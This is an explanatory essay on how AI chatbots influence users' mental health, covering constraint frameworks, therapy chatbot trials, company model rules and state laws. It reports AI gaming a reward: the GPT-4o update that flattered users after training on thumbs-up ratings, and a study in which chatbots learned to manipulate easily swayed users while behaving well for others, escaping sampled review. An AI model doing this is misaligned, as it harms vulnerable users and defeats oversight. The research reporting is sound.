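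Ammann's test relies on an ability that mental illness can weaken. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user of a recommendation algorithm who can steer it toward what she really wants only if she plans far enough ahead. Otherwise, it steers her. A severely depressed man may hardly be able to plan beyond today. He is easy to manipulate, so the test rightly requires caution, but he also needs help most. Compulsory feeding of a starving woman fails the test outright, though some patients are later grateful for it. Ammann offers her account as a starting point, and a fuller version could allow treatment that restores a person's ability to steer.

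An AI might also change people's idea of what steering is. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers a system that influences its users' views of what counts as manipulation. Those users might sincerely report that they were in charge. A rubric for judging real conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is open to this problem because it exempts "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's view and feels that the new position is authentically their own. The exemption would rightly clear much of what Ruth's therapist did, but the influence being judged may itself produce the feeling of authenticity.

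### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence people and try to set limits on that influence. They divide a person's wants into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments such as an identity, and values. The AI may improve the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints. The table shows how the constraints apply to Walter's treatment and to the pleasure electrode.

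| Constraint | What it requires | Walter's therapy | Electrode at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers don't conflict too much | May fail for a while | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement | The person isn't too dissatisfied at the end | Usually passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Wants don't move too far from a baseline | Depends on the baseline | Fails |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape wants don't grow | Passes | Passes |
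| Empowerment under uncertainty | If the AI is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open | Passes | Probably fails |

Judging influence by inner coherence can favor wireheading over therapy. A woman who wants only the current has no conflicting wants, while therapy may create a conflict in Walter by reviving his wish to see his friends when he still wishes to stay in bed. Kanwal and Tran would want his short-term wants to give way to his deeper commitments, but their formula only adds up disagreement between the layers. An AI could therefore satisfy the formula by talking an unwilling addict out of wanting to quit.

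Reflective endorsement depends on the person's judgment at the end, so the electrode passes this test as easily as it wins later approval. The electrode also passes the test of epistemic integrity, which resembles the ban on comforting falsehoods. Empowerment probably forbids the electrode, because the person's wants would change so much that the AI should hesitate to commit her to either the old wants or the new ones.

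Most of the restriction therefore comes from bounded influence. At each step, the AI measures the gap between what a person wants and what they would have wanted under a baseline policy, and the sum of these gaps must stay within a budget. Suppose Walter's interest in life would stay at 2 out of 10 without treatment, and therapy raises it to 3, 4, 5 and 6 over four months. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10.

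If Walter then stays well for a year, the gap of 4 recurs every month and uses another 48 of the budget, whereas if he relapses to 2, he uses no more. A lasting recovery therefore uses far more of the budget than a brief one. A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but the formula caps the gap itself. With a cap of 3, Walter could never reach 6, however slowly he improved.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the budget or the cap, and they describe the five constraints as one possible set. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for cases such as addiction, where leaving someone alone doesn't protect their freedom.

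They allow other baselines. In education, for instance, the AI's effect on a student might be compared with a human tutor's. For Walter, the equivalent would be a good human therapist. An AI that helped him as much as such a therapist would create no gap, while the electrode would create an enormous one. This version passes the two-sided test, but only because it draws the line according to the profession's current practice. In the United States in 1970, the profession's practice included trying to make gay patients straight.

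## Chatbots as therapists and the rules they work under

A good human therapist may be the right baseline for judging an AI's influence on a patient, but using that baseline requires evidence of how the two compare. Since 2025, researchers have run randomized trials of therapy chatbots, a few of which compared the chatbot with human help. Companies and lawmakers have also written rules for the chatbots that people already consult about their problems outside any trial.

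### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College began building the chatbot Therabot in 2019 and trained it on expert-written dialogues that imitate CBT sessions. It composes its own replies, while older therapy chatbots mostly chose theirs from scripts. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) describe its first randomized trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 the app for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

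National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical review of the trial, gives the average fall in depression scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27:

| Group | Fall after 4 weeks | Fall after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Depression symptoms fell by about 3.5 points more with Therabot than on the waiting list, and the advantage lasted after the prompts stopped. Anxiety and worry about weight also eased more with Therabot, with effect sizes of about 0.8 after four weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51 percent reduction in depression symptoms, but people on the waiting list improved too.

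The trial tested Therabot against a waiting list, which is easy to beat. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, about 60 percent had a university degree, and follow-up ended at eight weeks. Those given Therabot sent it 260 messages on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, had not expected people to treat it almost like a friend.

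Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Heinz said no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still available only in research studies, although anyone could download apps marketed as AI therapists.

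### Trials against stronger comparisons

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot called Kai with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list in a trial of 995 distressed Israeli students. After 12 weeks, anxiety was about two points lower on a 21-point scale in the Kai group than in either of the other groups. A companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), shows that anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 in both other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from anxiety rising in the other groups, and group therapy had no effect on anxiety compared with the waiting list.

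Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the others, and this heavier use accounted for their larger improvement in anxiety. The chatbot may have reached people whom nobody else was helping, or the students may have been coming to depend on it, and an anxiety score isn't enough to tell which.

In another trial, an ordinary chatbot did about as well as a specialized one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to three weeks of a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no help. Compared with no help, the effect sizes on the PHQ-9 depression scale were 0.47 for the app and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two chatbots.

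Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports a trial of a nine-week online CBT program with 263 adults who had social anxiety. Some received weekly written comments on their exercises from either an AI or one of 13 therapists, and the researchers deliberately misinformed half of these people about which. Scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with the AI's comments and to 26 with the therapists'. Neither the real source nor the stated one made a measurable difference. A licensed psychologist checked the AI's comments before they went out and never needed to change one. Everyone who got comments also worked through the same program, which may account for most of the improvement. The researchers plan a larger study to test whether the two kinds of comment are equivalent.

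Some people wrote back to the AI that nobody had ever understood them so well. When the researchers later offered to reveal who had written the comments, only about one in five wanted to know. The rest would not meet the condition that a person should know what changed them, but only because they declined to find out.

Pooled results are weaker. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 20 trials. The review found an effect size of 0.21 for depression, which was not distinguishable from zero under a stricter calculation, and no significant effect on anxiety. Only two of the trials had a low risk of bias. Negative feelings eased moderately but positive feelings did not rise significantly, which is roughly the opposite of what wireheading would produce.

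### Training on approval

The ChatGPT users in Kuta's trial were mostly talking to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model. In April 2025, about two months after the last of them joined, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. It praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and with a sample of users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

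This was an example of Goodhart's law in a product with hundreds of millions of users, because people give a thumbs-up for being told they are right as well as for being helped.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues had already shown a more worrying version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. The chatbots learned to recognize these users and tell them what they wanted to hear, for example by encouraging a harmful habit, while treating everyone else properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might have noticed nothing. Safety training sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

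Experiments have since found that real people reward flattery. Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that chatbots took the user's side far more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so an AI that asked for their later endorsement would have received it.

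How often this harms people is unknown. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, which found that it remains unclear how often chatbots flatter users and how the flattery affects them.

American courts may have to judge individual cases first. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) adds that the states are suing under consumer protection law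 and also accuse the chatbot of coaching people to commit suicide.

OpenAI answered that it has built stronger protections for young users than many competitors have, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, though "no system can be perfect". It wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The plaintiffs have not yet proved the harm they allege. It is difficult to show that a chatbot caused a suicide, because people in despair may turn to chatbots for the same reasons that put them at risk.

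### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026. Claude may try to change what people believe or do only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. This is close to the reasons rule, but it allows some appeals to emotion. Claude may not tell even white lies. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a treatable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that the signs are clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared.

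The constitution also forbids flattery and encouraging reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should show that it cares about their having other people to turn to. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend does them good, not out of compulsion, a contrast similar to Berridge's distinction between liking and wanting.

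OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also forbids the model to flatter users, steer them toward an agenda of its own, or, by default, mislead them. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania, under which the model should acknowledge the person's feelings without confirming a false belief. Under another addition, models should support people's ties to the rest of the world and avoid language that could isolate them or deepen their emotional reliance on the chatbot.

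These documents describe what the companies intend. OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery when it released the flattering update, but it had also used thumbs-up ratings in training. An inspector would need to see both the written rules and the training signals.

The table compares the two companies' rules with the nine candidate rules, and gives an example of the help a chatbot's users would lose under a strict version of each.

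| Candidate rule | Do the companies adopt it? | Help it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only illness | No | Encouragement before an exam |
| Set a ceiling on good feeling | No | Very little, since talk rarely lifts mood that far |
| Cause no intoxication | No | Help in arranging esketamine treatment |
| Keep feelings responsive to events | No | Calming someone after an insult |
| Work only through reasons | Anthropic, in a looser form | Breathing exercises and defusion |
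| Instill no comforting falsehoods | Largely, both | Telling a dying man that his estranged son has forgiven him |
| Leave desires alone | No, left to judgment | Help with quitting gambling |
| Never optimize a score | Only in part, since both still train on ratings | Adjusting a CBT program to the person's PHQ-9 score |
| Do only what the person will endorse | Anthropic, for reliance | Disagreeing with a delusion that the person may never give up |

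The companies have mostly adopted rules about how a chatbot may influence people. They leave the model to judge how happy people should end up and what they should want. Anthropic says so openly, and warns Claude against paternalism and moralizing as well as flattery. This approach avoids most of the drawbacks in the table, but it relies on the model's judgment in conversations that usually nobody else reads.

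### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois has a stricter law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, which requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered in the state. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans that a professional has not reviewed. Therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

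Illinois law almost reverses the illness rule, since it lets a chatbot cheer up healthy people but not treat sick ones. Therabot would be illegal there as a public service, because its staff read its replies only after patients had. The Swedish arrangement, in which a psychologist approved each comment before it was sent, comes closer to what Illinois allows.

The argument for the law is that someone must be accountable for mistakes, and staff had to step in 28 times during a trial of Therabot with 106 users. But the law disadvantages people who can't find a therapist. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Some of them will talk to a general chatbot instead, as Kuta's participants did, and a law aimed at services offered as therapy does little about that. The law may therefore push people from supervised chatbots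 toward unsupervised ones.

Other states regulate the conversation more directly. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. These rules barely reduce the help users get, but they would not stop a chatbot from flattering someone for years.

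### Positive alignment

Prohibitions don't specify what good a chatbot should do, and a chatbot banned from all influence could do nothing. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI research should aim to benefit people as well as prevent harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kringelbach, who helped develop the theory of wanting and liking. They argue that work on AI safety resembles psychology before the rise of positive psychology, when the field concentrated on what goes wrong in people. An AI that avoids every listed harm may still do its users no good, and engineers who fix flattery, distraction and false confidence one at a time may always be responding to problems after they appear.

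Positive alignment means building AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. Flourishing includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction with life, so bliss from an electrode would not be enough for a person to flourish. Laukkonen and colleagues expect what counts as flourishing to vary between cultures and between people.

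The proposal's main safeguard is that users write their own goals. The proposal distinguishes consented guidance, in which a person authorizes the AI to help them live up to their own higher aims, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets those aims. Suppose a man has told his chatbot that he wants to drink less and to phone his daughter on Sundays, and one Sunday evening he asks it to recommend a whisky. A chatbot that only obeyed would recommend one, and a paternalistic chatbot would refuse. A chatbot working under his authorization might mention his plan, ask whether he has phoned his daughter, and leave the decision to him. Someone who doesn't want these reminders could choose a system that only follows instructions. The proposal also calls for many centers of oversight, so that no single company or government defines the good life for everyone.

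The safeguard is weakest where the AI helps people write their goals. A lonely student who talks to a chatbot every night may come to list those talks among the things that make life worth living, and the chatbot will then be serving a goal it helped to create. People in a manic episode may authorize things they would refuse when well, so their authorization should come from a time when they were well, as in a self-binding directive.

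Flourishing is also hard to measure. Laukkonen and colleagues want to make it a technical target and write of maximizing it, but they also warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize. Engineers who trained a model on a flourishing score would face the same problem as with thumbs-up buttons, and the score would be harder to check. No one has shown that a model trained toward flourishing would flatter less. Laukkonen and colleagues support this hope by comparing their proposal to positive psychology, which can reduce psychiatric symptoms, but the benefits of its exercises are small.

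The proposal lets communities, as well as individuals, decide what the AI should promote. This protects minorities from a standard set in California, but a community can be wrong about its members. One that disapproved of homosexuality could set up its AI to encourage gay teenagers to change their desires, and describe this as flourishing by the community's standards. To prevent that, each teenager would need the right to reject the community's settings and a way to use another system without asking permission.
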